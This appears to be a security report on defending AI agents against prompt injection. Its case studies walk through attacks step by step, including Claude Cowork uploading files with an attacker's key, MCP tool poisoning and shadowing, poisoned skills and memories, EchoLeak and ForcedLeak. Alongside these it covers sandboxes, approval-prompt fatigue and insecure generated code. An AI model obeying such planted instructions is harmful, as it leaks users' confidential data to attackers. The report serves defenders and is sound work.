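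Because of this isolation, companies' security software, which runs on the real computer, cannot inspect the virtual machine. Administrators have to rely on event logs that they retrieve afterwards.

Most of the failures Anthropic reports came from software it had written around the standard sandboxing tools. In three cases, Claude Code processed material from a project folder before asking whether the developer trusted that folder. One project's settings file could make Claude Code run an attacker's command at startup. Anthropic now delays reading such settings until the developer has agreed to trust the folder.

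### Argus: limits that depend on the task

An ordinary sandbox applies the same limits to every task. A research system called Argus derives some of its limits from the user's request and enforces them in the kernel, the core of the operating system. Programs have to go through the kernel to open a file or a network connection, whatever text led the agent to run them. Kashyap, Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection*, illustrate it with a request to fix a failing test in a project folder:

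1. Argus takes the request from what the user typed and ignores everything the agent retrieves. A language model lists the files and addresses that the request names and what the agent may do with them. Here the agent may read and change the project's files. The administrator has separately approved a site that distributes Python packages.
2. Small programs attached to the kernel follow the agent and every process it starts. Ordinary reads go ahead. A network connection, a change to a file outside the project or the deletion of an older file has to wait for authorisation.
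3. An injection makes one process read the cloud credentials and pass them to another for uploading. Argus marks the first process as "tainted" because it opened a sensitive file, and the mark follows the data to the second.
4. The upload's destination is neither in the request nor on the approved list, so a second language model judges whether the connection fits the task. It rejects the upload, and Argus kills only the process that attempted it. The agent receives an error and carries on with the test.

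A tainted process cannot contact even the approved package site unless the second model agrees. Argus ends the whole session after ten interventions, so an injection cannot be used to probe the rules indefinitely.

Kashyap and colleagues built a benchmark of 126 attack scenarios in which agents run real commands. They ran each scenario five times and counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once.

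| Agent's model | Attacks that succeeded without Argus | Attacks that succeeded with Argus | Harmless runs with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.3% | 38.9% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.9% | 27.9% | 4.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 56.8% | 36.9% | 27.9% |

The agents' task completion rate fell by an average of only 0.7 percentage points. On GPT-5.1, Argus also did better than CaMeL, which let 45.2% of attacks through and reduced task completion to 77.0%, although this comparison comes from Argus's own developers.

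More than a third of attacks still succeeded against Argus on two of the models, which is a lot for a defence that holds risky operations until it has authorised them. Argus did well against attacks with conspicuous effects, such as running an attacker's program. It did much worse when the attack used web requests, searches or file reads that a legitimate task might also need. In those three categories, between 53% and 80% of attacks succeeded on every model except Opus. The kernel can identify a connection, but a language model again has to judge its purpose.

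Argus is also better suited to coding agents than to the office assistant. If the assistant's mail is stored with an online provider, reading the inbox and forwarding messages to an attacker may both look like traffic to that provider at the kernel level. Only the mail service, or the software that makes the tool call, can distinguish them.

### When an approved address carries the data out

Claude Cowork's allowlist failed in this way within days of the product's release in January 2026. In PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, the security company showed how a user could lose a confidential loan document:

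1. The user connects a folder of property files to Cowork and adds a document found online. The document claims to explain how to analyse such files, but also contains hidden instructions.
2. The user asks Cowork to analyse the folder with the document's help.
3. The hidden text supplies the attacker's own API key, a code that identifies a customer's account with Anthropic. It tells the agent to upload the largest file to Anthropic's file-storage service with that key.
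4. The network proxy finds Anthropic's address on the allowlist, since Cowork cannot work without it, and lets the upload through.
5. The attacker opens the file from their own Anthropic account.

In PromptArmor's demonstration, Cowork never asked the user to approve anything. The demonstration used Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, but PromptArmor also got the stronger Opus 4.5 to leak customer records by the same method. Johann Rehberger had described the method in Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* before Cowork existed, and PromptArmor writes that Anthropic acknowledged his report without fixing the problem.

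Anthropic later wrote that it had thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations and should have treated each entry as a grant of capabilities. Approving the address also approved everything anyone could do there, including uploading files to a stranger's account. The company added a second proxy, inside the virtual machine, that inspects requests to Anthropic and passes only those carrying that session's token, so it rejects requests that use an attacker's key. Anthropic could not easily make this check on its own servers, because requests from Cowork look the same there as those from any other customer.

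The same problem can arise with any approved service that lets anyone open an account and store data, such as a code-hosting site or a cloud drive. An allowlist that lists only the service's name cannot distinguish the company's account from the attacker's. Safer rules also check the account, or allow downloads but not uploads. Taint tracking like Argus's helps only if the administrator has marked the right files as sensitive. By default, Argus protects stores of passwords and keys, so it would probably have allowed a loan document to be sent to an approved address.

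### How well people review approval prompts

Meta's rule and many of the designs above leave difficult cases to a person. Claude Code originally asked for approval of almost everything, including file changes, commands and network use. Anthropic has since published unusually detailed figures on how people respond to these requests.

Anthropic reported in earlier posts that users approved 93% of these prompts, and in August 2026 it put the figure at 97%. A high approval rate does not necessarily show carelessness, since most of the commands were probably safe. To measure whether people notice the dangerous ones, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for what appeared to be a study of coding. During each session, the software replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early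 in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Auto mode's checks blocked 89% of the same commands. In 800 cases auto mode blocked a command that the tester had approved, and in six it would have allowed a command that the tester refused.

The experiment is good evidence that attention fades, but it may exaggerate how badly people perform in their own work. The testers worked on an artificial project and had nothing of their own to lose. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because its customers dislike interruptions. The company offers some evidence from real use, taken from sessions that its safety systems had already flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed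 in other ways.

People also avoid the prompts. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Without automated approval, these users would probably have run commands with no approval step.

Anthropic first responded with the sandbox, which removed the need for most approval prompts. It then introduced auto mode, which has been the default on several Claude Code plans since August 2026. In October it announced the same default for most other Claude apps on its individual and Team plans. When auto mode starts, Claude Code suspends the user's broadest standing permissions, such as one that allows any Python program, because they would let dangerous commands bypass the check.

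Anthropic's auto mode, which automates the approval of an agent's actions, missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic accepts that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully, and still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to live systems.

Human review probably works better when people make fewer decisions and have more information about each. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some of those rejections must reflect taste rather than safety, but they suggest that people read the plans. Experienced users approve more actions automatically than beginners, but they also interrupt the agent more often when it goes wrong. OpenAI recommends that an approval prompt show the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination.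 For the office assistant, "Send Dana's personnel record to an address outside the company?" helps the employee judge the request better than "Allow the email tool?"

### MCP tools that carry instructions

MCP lets a user connect an agent to servers that other people write or run. Each server supplies tool descriptions that go into the model's input, so a hostile supplier can insert instructions there even before the agent reads an email.

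In *MCP Security Notification* (2025), the security company Invariant Labs used the term "tool poisoning" for malicious instructions in a tool's description and demonstrated the attack on the coding agent Cursor. Its test server offered a tool for adding two numbers. The tool's description also contained instructions to read the user's private login key and a file that often holds credentials for other tools, and to pass their contents to the tool as an extra input. Cursor followed these instructions. It asked the user to confirm the call, but the confirmation window did not display the full input, so even an attentive user could not have seen the stolen key.

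In a second experiment, Cursor was connected to a trusted email server as well as the hostile one. The adding tool's description gave false information about how the email tool worked. Cursor then sent every email to the attacker, even when the user had named another recipient. Invariant Labs calls this "shadowing". The hostile tool's description can change how the agent uses the trusted tool even if the hostile tool never runs. If the office assistant had both servers, the log would show only ordinary calls to the company's email tool, with the wrong address among the arguments.

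A server can change a tool's description after the user has approved it, so approval at installation does not solve the problem. PolicyLayer summarises another Invariant Labs demonstration, in which a server first offered a harmless "fact of the day" tool. The second time the server started, it supplied a new description that made the agent forward the user's WhatsApp history through a separate, legitimate server. The attack works on any client that keeps an approval without checking whether the tool has changed.

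Users and developers have several defences, and each leaves something out:

| Defence | How it works | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Pinning | The client stores a fingerprint of the approved version and refuses the tool if the fingerprint changes | A tool that was hostile from the start |
| Signing | The publisher attaches a cryptographic signature, which the client verifies | A dishonest publisher, or an honest one whose signing key an attacker has stolen |
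| Review | A person or a scanner examines the tool before use and again after each change | Instructions that resemble normal guidance |
| Isolation | The developer keeps servers in separate sessions or controls what data passes between them | Misuse of the permissions that one server has by itself |
| Authorisation | The server checks whether the client may call it | Hostile text from a server that the user chose to connect |

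Invariant Labs released a scanner, MCP-Scan, that looks for poisoned and altered tool descriptions. Pinning would have stopped the WhatsApp attack, but it is less effective with a remote server, because the owner can change the program without changing its description. Even a trustworthy server can deliver hostile text. For example, Anthropic describes a trusted GitHub connection that loads a stranger's project file into the model's input. Pinning, signatures and code review can show that the connection is sound, but they do not check the content that comes through it. Anthropic therefore recommends checking the results of network tools as strictly as web pages, and trying an unfamiliar remote tool on fake data first.

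MCP's authorisation rules cover only who may use a server. *How We Contain Claude*, a page on the personal site wal.sh, notes that the specification makes authorisation optional and excludes local servers that communicate through standard input and output. Such a server usually runs with the user's own access rights, so its security depends more on the sandbox than on MCP.

OpenAI advises companies to keep a register of approved tools, with an owner and an expected effect for each. If an update adds a write action to a read-only tool, the company should block that action until the owner has reviewed it. For example, if the company approved the office assistant's calendar tool for looking up meetings, an update could not let the tool send invitations without the owner's review.

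Other software on the same computer can also interfere with an agent. In July 2026, Manifold Security disclosed that any extension in a user's browser could make Anthropic's Claude for Chrome read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and calendar (Constantin, 2026, *AI agent security*). Claude for Chrome ran certain built-in tasks when the user clicked on them, but did not check that the click was real, so another extension could forge one. Manifold considered the flaw more serious when the user had allowed Claude to act without asking, because the reading then happened silently. Training the model to ignore injections would not have helped, because the software accepted the forged command as the user's own and the model did not have to mistake data for instructions. In September, The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants* (2026) reported that researchers had used a single extension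 to hijack AI features in five browser products, including Chrome and Edge.

### Poisoned skills and memories

A skill is a file of instructions, sometimes with programs attached, for an agent on how to do a particular job. The document in the Cowork attack was disguised as one. Malicious instructions in skills are hard to defend against because a skill is supposed to contain instructions, so an extra one does not look out of place.

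In tests, current models resisted injections in retrieved content better than attacks through MCP or poisoned skills. In *ClawGuard*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) ran five models without added defences. The models resisted at least 92.8% of attacks on three benchmarks of injections in web pages and other retrieved content, an average of 62.1% and 75.9% on two benchmarks of attacks through MCP, and only 56.7% on a benchmark of poisoned skills. A likely reason is that models are trained to distrust tool results but normally have to follow tool descriptions and skills.

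ClawGuard adds two checks. Before the agent first uses a skill, a language model inspects it and either rejects it or records its approval. Any change to the skill's file triggers a new inspection. ClawGuard also derives rules from the user's request, asks the user to confirm them before the agent calls any tool, and then checks every call against them. With both checks in place, the models resisted 86.7% of the skill attacks and between 89% and 95% of the MCP attacks. Because some skill attacks still succeeded, a company has good reason to prefer skills that its own staff have written and reviewed, as OpenAI recommends.

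*APEX* applies the same contract to every action, whether a tool result, an MCP server or a skill prompted it, rather than judging the skill's text. In its developers' tests, no adaptive attack succeeded through any of the three. This result depends on someone having registered every tool and skill beforehand, with a description of what it can affect. APEX's guarantee does not cover actions that bypass the registered interfaces.

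An injection can outlast its session if the agent saves it to memory. Many agents save notes about the user, project instructions or the state of a long task, and load them again at the next start. If the hostile email got the office assistant to save a false fact, such as a new address for payroll queries, the assistant could use that address weeks later to answer an innocent question. By then the email might be gone, and the address would look like something the employee had told the assistant. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes an analysis of this threat, published in August 2026 by the security company Forcepoint, in which the false memory starts as hidden text on a web page.

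Several of the defences already described can be extended to memory. A provenance label could be stored with each note, so that a note derived from an outsider's email is still marked as untrusted when the agent loads it. OpenAI recommends isolating and reviewing stored material, and preventing it from silently redirecting sensitive actions. Anthropic expects agents will increasingly need detectors that scan their saved files at the start of each session. A simpler precaution is to require the employee's approval before the assistant saves anything it learned from an outside source, though this adds another prompt that the employee may approve without reading.

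Saved text can also spread from one agent to another. The Hacker News' *AI "Mind Viruses" Can Spread Between Agents Through Persistent Prompt Files* (2026) reports that researchers at Anthropic and the Swiss university EPFL demonstrated this with files that agents keep between sessions. A one-paragraph warning nearly eliminated the spread. That is encouraging for such a short addition, but earlier prompt warnings have also looked strong, and the one that protected Gemini 2.0 became less effective once an attacker tuned an injection against it.

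## Treating model output as untrusted when other software receives it

Permissions and sandboxes limit what the office assistant can do with its tools, but they do not make its output safe. A browser displays its summary, a database may run its query, and a developer may install a package it recommends. In each case, a hostile email may have influenced the text, and the text can be wrong even without an attacker.

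The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) uses the term "improper output handling" for the failure to treat model output as untrusted when passing it to other software. Its *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* mainly advises treating the model like any other user and validating its responses before other software acts on them. Anyone who can influence the prompt can influence the output, so a program that executes the output unchecked gives that person indirect access to whatever the program can do.

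OWASP (2026) published the current edition of its list of the ten main risks for language-model applications in August. Improper output handling fell from fifth place to tenth, the largest drop of any entry. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), the entry's scope still grew, and it now includes terminals that execute control codes hidden in text and programs that automatically load images or other resources named in a model's output. A vote among practitioners counts for three quarters of the ranking, and a record of real incidents counts for the rest. Tenth place is therefore a poor guide to the risk in a particular product, especially one that displays model output as a web page.

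### Web pages, databases, commands and files

The right defence depends on the receiving program, since a character that is harmless in an email can be part of a command in a database.

| Receiving program | What hostile output can do | Standard defence | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web page | Run a script with the reader's login | Encode the output, and restrict what the page may load | False statements in plain text |
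| Database | Read, change or delete records | Parameterised queries and a restricted account | A wrong value in the right place |
| Command shell | Run an extra command | Start one fixed program with a list of separate arguments | An argument that the program treats as an option |
| File system | Read or overwrite a file outside the intended folder | Work out the full path and check that it lies inside the folder | The wrong file inside the folder |
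| Terminal | Hide or alter what the user sees | Remove control codes | Misleading plain text |

Encoding replaces characters that have a special meaning. In a web page, `<` becomes `&lt;`, so the browser displays a script as text instead of running it. If the assistant's summary needs headings or bold type, the software can allow that formatting and discard the rest. A content security policy, sent with the page, adds a second layer by listing the addresses from which the browser may load scripts, images and other material.

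Parameterised queries, the fix for SQL injection, work well when the developer writes the command and the model supplies only a value:

```
SELECT date, subject FROM emails WHERE sender = ?
```

The question mark stands for the model's value. This protection is lost if the model writes the whole query, because no trusted command remains to keep separate. In OWASP's example, a user asks a chat feature to delete every table in a database, and the model writes a valid query that does so. A feature that lets the model write queries needs a database account that can only read the permitted tables. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre suggests a strict query builder, which assembles queries from a limited set of operations.

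Commands need a similar separation:

```
unsafe:  run("convert " + filename)
safer:   run(["convert", filename])
```

The unsafe version gives the shell a single string, and the shell may interpret a semicolon in the file name as the start of another command. The safer version starts one program and passes it the file name as data. The program might still interpret a name that begins with a hyphen as an option, so the calling software should check the name as well. The Isle of Man guidance says never to execute model output automatically. A coding agent cannot follow that rule because it has to run commands, so it must rely on a sandbox instead.

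### What a schema guarantees

A schema specifies which fields a tool call must have and what each may contain. For the office assistant's email tool it might be:

```
to        one of: priya@firm.example, marco@firm.example
subject   text, at most 100 characters
body      text
```

Software can enforce a schema while the model writes a tool call. At each step, it sets the probability of every token that would break the schema to zero, and the model chooses from the rest. The call then matches the schema even if the model has read a hostile email, unless the output reaches a length limit and is cut off. Asking for the format in the prompt does not guarantee a match.

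The guarantee covers only the output's form. The schema above stops the assistant from writing to the attacker because the attacker is not on the list. If the `to` field accepted any valid email address, the attacker's address would pass. The `body` field can hold a confidential record, a false bank account number or a script that an insecure mail program would run. A schema also cannot show whether the employee wanted Marco to receive anything.

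Limiting a field to a few permitted values gives much more protection than only requiring a valid format. A field with 16 permitted values can carry at most four bits of information per call, whereas a free-text field can carry a whole document. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study of an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, recommends an output gate that combines schemas with other checks. The gate would also remove links to unapproved sites, scan for passwords and personal data, and send risky outputs to a person.

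### Links and images that load automatically

An image in the assistant's answer can send data out as soon as the browser displays it. A link normally needs a click, but some chat applications, such as Slack and Discord, fetch links automatically to show previews. PromptArmor notes that an agent answering through such an application can leak data the moment it replies. The remedy is to turn off previews where the application allows it. Willison (2024) relays Johann Rehberger's advice that software posting to Slack can do this for its own messages.

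Clickable links are dangerous too, because the visible text of a link may not show what its address contains. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a leak in Microsoft 365 Copilot discovered in February 2024. A hostile email made Copilot search the user's inbox and put the results into a link as invisible characters. Microsoft fixed it that July. Amazon dealt with a similar problem in its assistant Q by no longer displaying links. Removing links is the most reliable defence, but it makes an assistant less useful for research.

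### EchoLeak

In January 2025, the security company Aim Security found a more serious leak in Copilot, which it named EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). The attacker only had to send an email. When an employee later asked Copilot about an internal matter, Copilot retrieved the email together with the company's own files. Its answer contained an image whose address included confidential data, and the employee's browser sent the data out when it tried to load the image.

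Microsoft had controls at several points along this path. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, explains how the attack got past each one:

| Control | What it was for | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Injection classifier | Keeping hostile emails away from the model | The email addressed its instructions to the human recipient and never mentioned AI |
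| Link removal | Deleting links to outside sites from answers | It recognised the usual way of writing a link but missed an alternative format |
| Image removal | Deleting outside images from answers | It had the same gap |
| Content security policy | Limiting the sites from which the browser could load images | An approved Microsoft Teams address would fetch other addresses on request |
| Source references | Showing which documents an answer came from | The email asked the recipient not to refer to it, and Copilot left it out |

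No control separated the attacker's email from the company's internal files. Ravia calls this a "scope violation", because text from outside the company directed the model to internal data. The email was long and covered many workplace topics so that Copilot would retrieve it in response to many different questions.

The content security policy failed for much the same reason as Claude Cowork's network allowlist: the approved Teams service could contact sites that the policy did not allow. Ravia's team had first found a similar route through SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service, but that route required the victim to accept an invitation, while the Teams route required no action from the victim.

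Microsoft took five months to fix the problem. Goldman reports in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (2025) that the company tried a first fix in April and found further problems in May. It made the final repair on its own servers, so customers did not need to do anything, and it said the flaw had not affected any of them. Microsoft did not explain the repair in its statement to Goldman, but according to Reddy and Gujral, it began stripping the alternative link format and embedded images from incoming outside content.

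In July 2025, Microsoft distinguished probabilistic defences, such as classifiers, from deterministic ones, which rule out a particular attack altogether. It lists blocking image-based leaks and certain untrusted links as deterministic defences. According to its Copilot documentation, Microsoft has also removed unnecessary routes by which data could leave, and sending an email requires the user's action or approval.

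Some link rules have loosened. Directions on Microsoft (2025) reported in June that Copilot Chat would check a link's reputation when the user clicked it, and would stop removing links whose address appeared in the material retrieved for the answer. This exception is safe only if the software compares the whole address. An attacker's email can be part of the retrieved material, so if the software compared only part of the address, a link in that email could let through another link to the same site with the company's secret added. The attacker can't put that full address in the email without already knowing the secret.

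Ravia wrote that no setting available to administrators could have prevented EchoLeak. A setting that might have prevented it is now in public preview, with general release due in late January 2027. According to Office 365 for IT Pros' *DLP Prevents Microsoft 365 Copilot from Processing External Email* (2026), the setting stops Copilot from using any email from outside the company. It applies to old messages as well as new ones, so Copilot may suddenly answer the same question differently. It also treats mail from a sister company with its own Microsoft 365 account as external. Many firms will be unwilling to have Copilot ignore mail from customers and suppliers, and Office 365 for IT Pros suggests applying the setting only to likely targets such as executives.

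Reddy and Gujral rated eight defences against the steps of EchoLeak by judgement, without running experiments. They expected a strict content security policy, a list of approved addresses, a controlled image proxy or human review to stop the automatic leak. They did not expect labelling outside text or restricting the output format to be enough. Copilot already had a content security policy, so a strict one would have to exclude every service that can forward a request elsewhere.

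### The expired domain that Salesforce still trusted

A list of approved addresses can also become unsafe even if nobody changes it. In 2025 the security company Noma found a flaw it named ForcedLeak in Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for customer-service and sales agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* lists the flaw's severity score as 9.4 out of 10.

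Noma's researchers put instructions into a public form that potential customers use to send enquiries. When an employee asked the agent about the researchers' entry, the agent collected customers' email addresses and wrote them into the web address of an image. Salesforce's content security policy should have stopped the browser from requesting an image from an unknown site, but it still allowed a domain whose registration had expired (Willison, 2025). The researchers had registered that domain, so the browser sent them the email addresses when it requested the image.

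ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection* dates Noma's report to 28 July 2025 and the main fix to 8 September. Salesforce regained control of the domain and began to enforce a list of trusted addresses in the services that run its agents. According to The Hacker News (2025), this stops the agents from sending output to an address outside the list.

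The new list needs the same upkeep as the old one, because a domain's entry in a security policy stays in force after the company's registration of that domain expires. Giving each entry an owner and a review date, and removing a domain from every policy before its registration expires, would have prevented this leak even with the attacker in full control of the agent.

### OpenAI's Safe Url

Safe Url, ChatGPT's check on outgoing data, does not classify whole sites as trusted or untrusted. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) gives two reasons: a trusted site may redirect visitors to an untrusted one, and a short list of trusted sites would produce so many warnings that users would learn to ignore them. The security company Tenable found the redirect problem in an earlier ChatGPT link check, which accepted every address on one search engine's domain, including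 links that led elsewhere.

Safe Url instead asks whether the exact address was already public:

1. A separate program explores the public web, much as a search engine does, and records the addresses it finds. It has no access to users' conversations or accounts.
2. When the agent is about to load an address automatically, the software looks for that complete address in the record.
3. If the address is there, the agent loads it. An address that existed independently of the conversation is unlikely to contain the user's secrets.
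4. If the address is missing, the software either tells the agent to try a different site or shows the user a warning before anything loads.

Suppose the hostile email makes the assistant try to open an address on the attacker's site that ends with an employee's salary. The record may include the attacker's home page, but it won't include that address, so the software does not load it automatically.

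OpenAI applies this check to page visits in its Atlas browser and to searches and page visits in Deep Research, its research agent. When ChatGPT builds or connects to a small application, the application runs in a sandbox that requests consent if it detects unexpected communication.

The check also stops many harmless links. OpenAI's help page gives the example of a car-search link that includes the user's city, which is useful to the search but is also information about the user. ChatGPT also requires confirmation of every link to websites that opt out of being catalogued by OpenAI. Each confirmation depends on the user paying attention, and users' attention faded quickly in Anthropic's experiment with approval prompts.

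OpenAI promises only that the agent will not quietly leak data through the address itself. A public page can still contain false information or an injection. Requiring an exact match with a catalogued address also still allows small leaks, because the choice of page can carry information. If an attacker owned 1,024 catalogued pages, a hijacked agent could reveal up to ten bits by choosing which one to visit. This is slower than copying a whole document into an address, but several visits would be enough to leak a short code.

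For the same purpose, Anthropic restricts which links Claude's page-fetching tool can open. Willison had admired this design, but reported in 2026 that Ayush Paul had found a vulnerability in it.

### How often AI-written code has security flaws

Generated code can be dangerous even when no attacker has manipulated the model. A model that writes a web form may leave out the encoding step described above, and the company that installs the form then has an ordinary vulnerability.

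The longest series of measurements comes from Veracode, a company that sells code-scanning tools. It gives models 80 short programming tasks, each with a secure and an insecure solution. Security Today's *AI-Generated Code Poses Major Security Risks* (2025) reports that more than 100 models introduced a flaw in 45% of cases. Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) adds 11 newer models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best, with secure code in 68% of tasks, while six of the 11 scored between 50% and 53%. The average pass rate was 56%. It had started at 55%, according to The Next Web's *AI writes half our code now* (2026), even though models now almost always produce code that compiles. Models built for programming did no better than general ones.

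Pass rates vary widely around the average, depending on the type of flaw. Veracode's *Is AI-Generated Code Secure?* (2026) reports a pass rate of only 15% for cross-site scripting, the flaw that lets a stranger's text run as a script in a web page.

Veracode has a commercial interest in alarming results, but others have found similar rates. *Broken by Default* (2026) gave seven older models 500 security-relevant prompts each and checked the code by formal verification, which uses mathematical reasoning to establish whether a flaw can occur. On average, 55.8% of outputs were vulnerable, ranging from 48.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 62.4% for GPT-4o.

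Both studies used single pieces of code, whereas two benchmarks for coding agents set larger tasks and also require the code to work. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026) ran six leading agents on 450 tasks, with separate tests for function and security. The agents' code worked in 73.6% to 91.3% of tasks, but the best agent produced working, secure code in only 25.1%. SecureVibeBench, which *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) summarises, has 105 tasks based on real vulnerabilities in 41 open-source projects. The best combination of agent and model succeeded 23.8% of the time.

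Other tests give much better results. In *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026), Claude Code with Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 produced working and secure code in 86.7% of sessions on 48 tasks. These figures are compatible because the tests have different requirements. According to *MACGen* (2026), for example, CWEval checks each piece of code for one particular weakness, while BaxBench runs several kinds of attack against a complete server application. A model that made each security decision correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, would pass a test of one decision 90% of the time and a test of ten decisions about 35% of the time.

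No single figure can therefore describe how insecure AI-written code is. Veracode's series is the best evidence on change over time because its tasks stayed comparable, and it shows almost no improvement in the average. The agent benchmarks suggest that the newest systems still make security errors in most large tasks, even when their code does what the user asked.

### Which checks on generated code help

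Static analysis, which searches code for known insecure patterns without running it, takes less effort than other checks but misses many weaknesses. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) cites a study of code from GitHub Copilot in which the tool CodeQL found the targeted weakness in 18.46% of samples, whereas manual inspection found it in 73.84%. The detector in another benchmark caught 79% of the weaknesses that people had labelled, so the result depends heavily on the tool and the rules it applies. The manual inspectors knew which weakness to look for, so a busy colleague reviewing ordinary code would probably find fewer.

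Ordinary tests show whether code works, not whether it is secure. The Sonnet 5.5 experiment compared SecGent, the researchers' own method, with two instructions given to Claude Code. In SecGent, the model evaluates its code for security as well as function. Each figure is a share of sessions.

| Method | Code works | Code is secure | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, told to check that its code works | 94.2% | 87.1% | 86.7% |
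| Claude Code, told to write working and secure code | 88.8% | 91.2% | 87.9% |
| SecGent | 93.3% | 93.8% | 93.3% |

The general instruction to be secure made the code safer but broke more of it, so the combined result hardly improved. SecGent raised the combined result by almost seven points over the first method. The gain is useful, but it was reported by SecGent's developers and is based on only 48 tasks.

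More specific instructions may help more. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.5 on BaxBench. The rate of correct and secure code was 0.61 without a reminder and 0.82 with one that named the weaknesses relevant to the task. Published results for the same model show a smaller rise, from 0.56 to 0.69. A real developer seldom has such a list in advance, so the study also tested general security requirements. With only 28 pairs of results, it had about a 14% chance of detecting an improvement of 12.5 percentage points, so it could neither confirm nor rule out a benefit of that size.

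In the study's main run, six tasks passed without security requirements but failed with them. In four of the six, the code was stricter than the benchmark expected. For example, it required passwords of at least eight characters, while the test used a shorter one. Faulty tests may therefore account for some of the lost functionality in such experiments.

Attacking the finished program is the most convincing test because it shows whether a flaw is exploitable. The Last Secure Code Benchmark validated its security tests on both a vulnerable and a repaired version of each program. A company that fixes a flaw can do the same by keeping a test that fails on the old code and passes on the new.

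### Invented package names

Programmers build most software from packages, ready-made components that they download from public registries. Models sometimes recommend packages that do not exist. An attacker can publish malware under the invented name, and the next developer or agent that follows the recommendation will install it. Security researchers call this "slopsquatting".

*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) measured how often that year's leading models invented package names. The model with the lowest rate still did so 1,098 times over 39,969 prompts, or about once every 36 prompts, producing 605 different names. Every model invented more names for Python than for JavaScript, the reverse of an earlier study's finding. Somebody had already registered some of the names, at least one with malware.

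Smaller models that people run on their own computers may do worse. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) examined 823 package recommendations from such models and flagged 179, or 21.7%. Half of the flagged names did not exist in Python's public registry, and the other half existed but had suspicious descriptions. The second group includes some innocent mistakes, such as `skimage`, the name programmers use in their code for the package `scikit-image`. But an attacker can exploit this confusion by registering the shorter name.

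Checking that a package exists would therefore have caught only half of the flagged names, and it fails when an attacker has already registered the name, which is the case that matters. It is safer to let the build system install only packages that the company has reviewed, at fixed versions, from its own copy of the registry. If a coding agent then asks for an invented package, the installation fails, and a developer has to look up the name before anyone can add it.

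## Measuring how well a system resists injection

Testers measure an agent's resistance to injection by attacking it while it works on ordinary tasks. They count how often the attacks succeed and how often the agent still completes the task. Two tests of the same agent can give very different results, often because one allows the attacker more attempts or a better chance to learn from failed ones.

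### What testers count

A scenario pairs a user's request with an attacker's goal. For the office assistant, the user might ask for a summary of the morning's mail, while the attacker might want an employee's record sent outside the company. An attempt is one run of the agent with one version of the hostile text.

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Utility | Harmless tasks completed while nobody is attacking, divided by all harmless tasks |
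| Utility under attack | Attacked runs in which the agent completes the user's task and does nothing for the attacker, divided by all attacked runs |
| Attack success per attempt | Successful attempts divided by all attempts |
| Attack success per scenario within k attempts | Scenarios in which at least one of the first k attempts succeeds, divided by all scenarios |

The rate per attempt and the rate per scenario are the same if a tester makes only one attempt in each scenario, but they differ once the attacker can try again.

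An attack success rate means little without the utility figure, because an agent that refused every request would never carry out an attack. A weak agent can also look secure. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, probably because weaker models often failed at the attacker's task even when they tried it.

### From one attempt to many

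If each attempt succeeds independently with probability `p`, the chance that at least one of `k` attempts succeeds is

```
1 − (1 − p)^k
```

At 2% per attempt, an attacker with 15 attempts gets through about 26% of the time, since 0.98^15 is about 0.74.

Published rates are usually averages over many scenarios, and putting an average into this formula can give a badly wrong answer. Consider two agents, each tested in 40 scenarios:

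| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate per attempt in each scenario | 2% in all 40 | 80% in one, 0% in the other 39 |
| Average success rate per attempt | 2% | 2% |
| Scenarios that fall within 15 attempts | 26% | 2.5% |
| Chance of at least one success if the attacker tries every scenario once | 55% | 80% |

The right method is to apply the formula to each scenario and then take the average. With `n` scenarios and a rate of `p_s` in scenario `s`, the expected share that falls within `k` attempts is

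```
(1/n) × Σ [1 − (1 − p_s)^k]
```

If attempts are independent, calculating with the average rate gives the highest result possible for that average. Agent A reaches this maximum because all its scenarios are equally vulnerable.

Agent B is not necessarily safer. An attacker who finds its weak scenario has an 80% chance of succeeding on the first try, and that scenario might be the one in which the agent makes payments. A table of results by scenario would show this weakness, which an average hides.

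The formula can also underestimate how often attacks succeed, because attackers learn from their failures. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found that a standard fixed attack never succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini. With `p` at zero, the formula predicts no successes however many attempts the attacker makes. But an automated attacker that revised its text after each failure succeeded in 75% of scenarios within 800 attempts.

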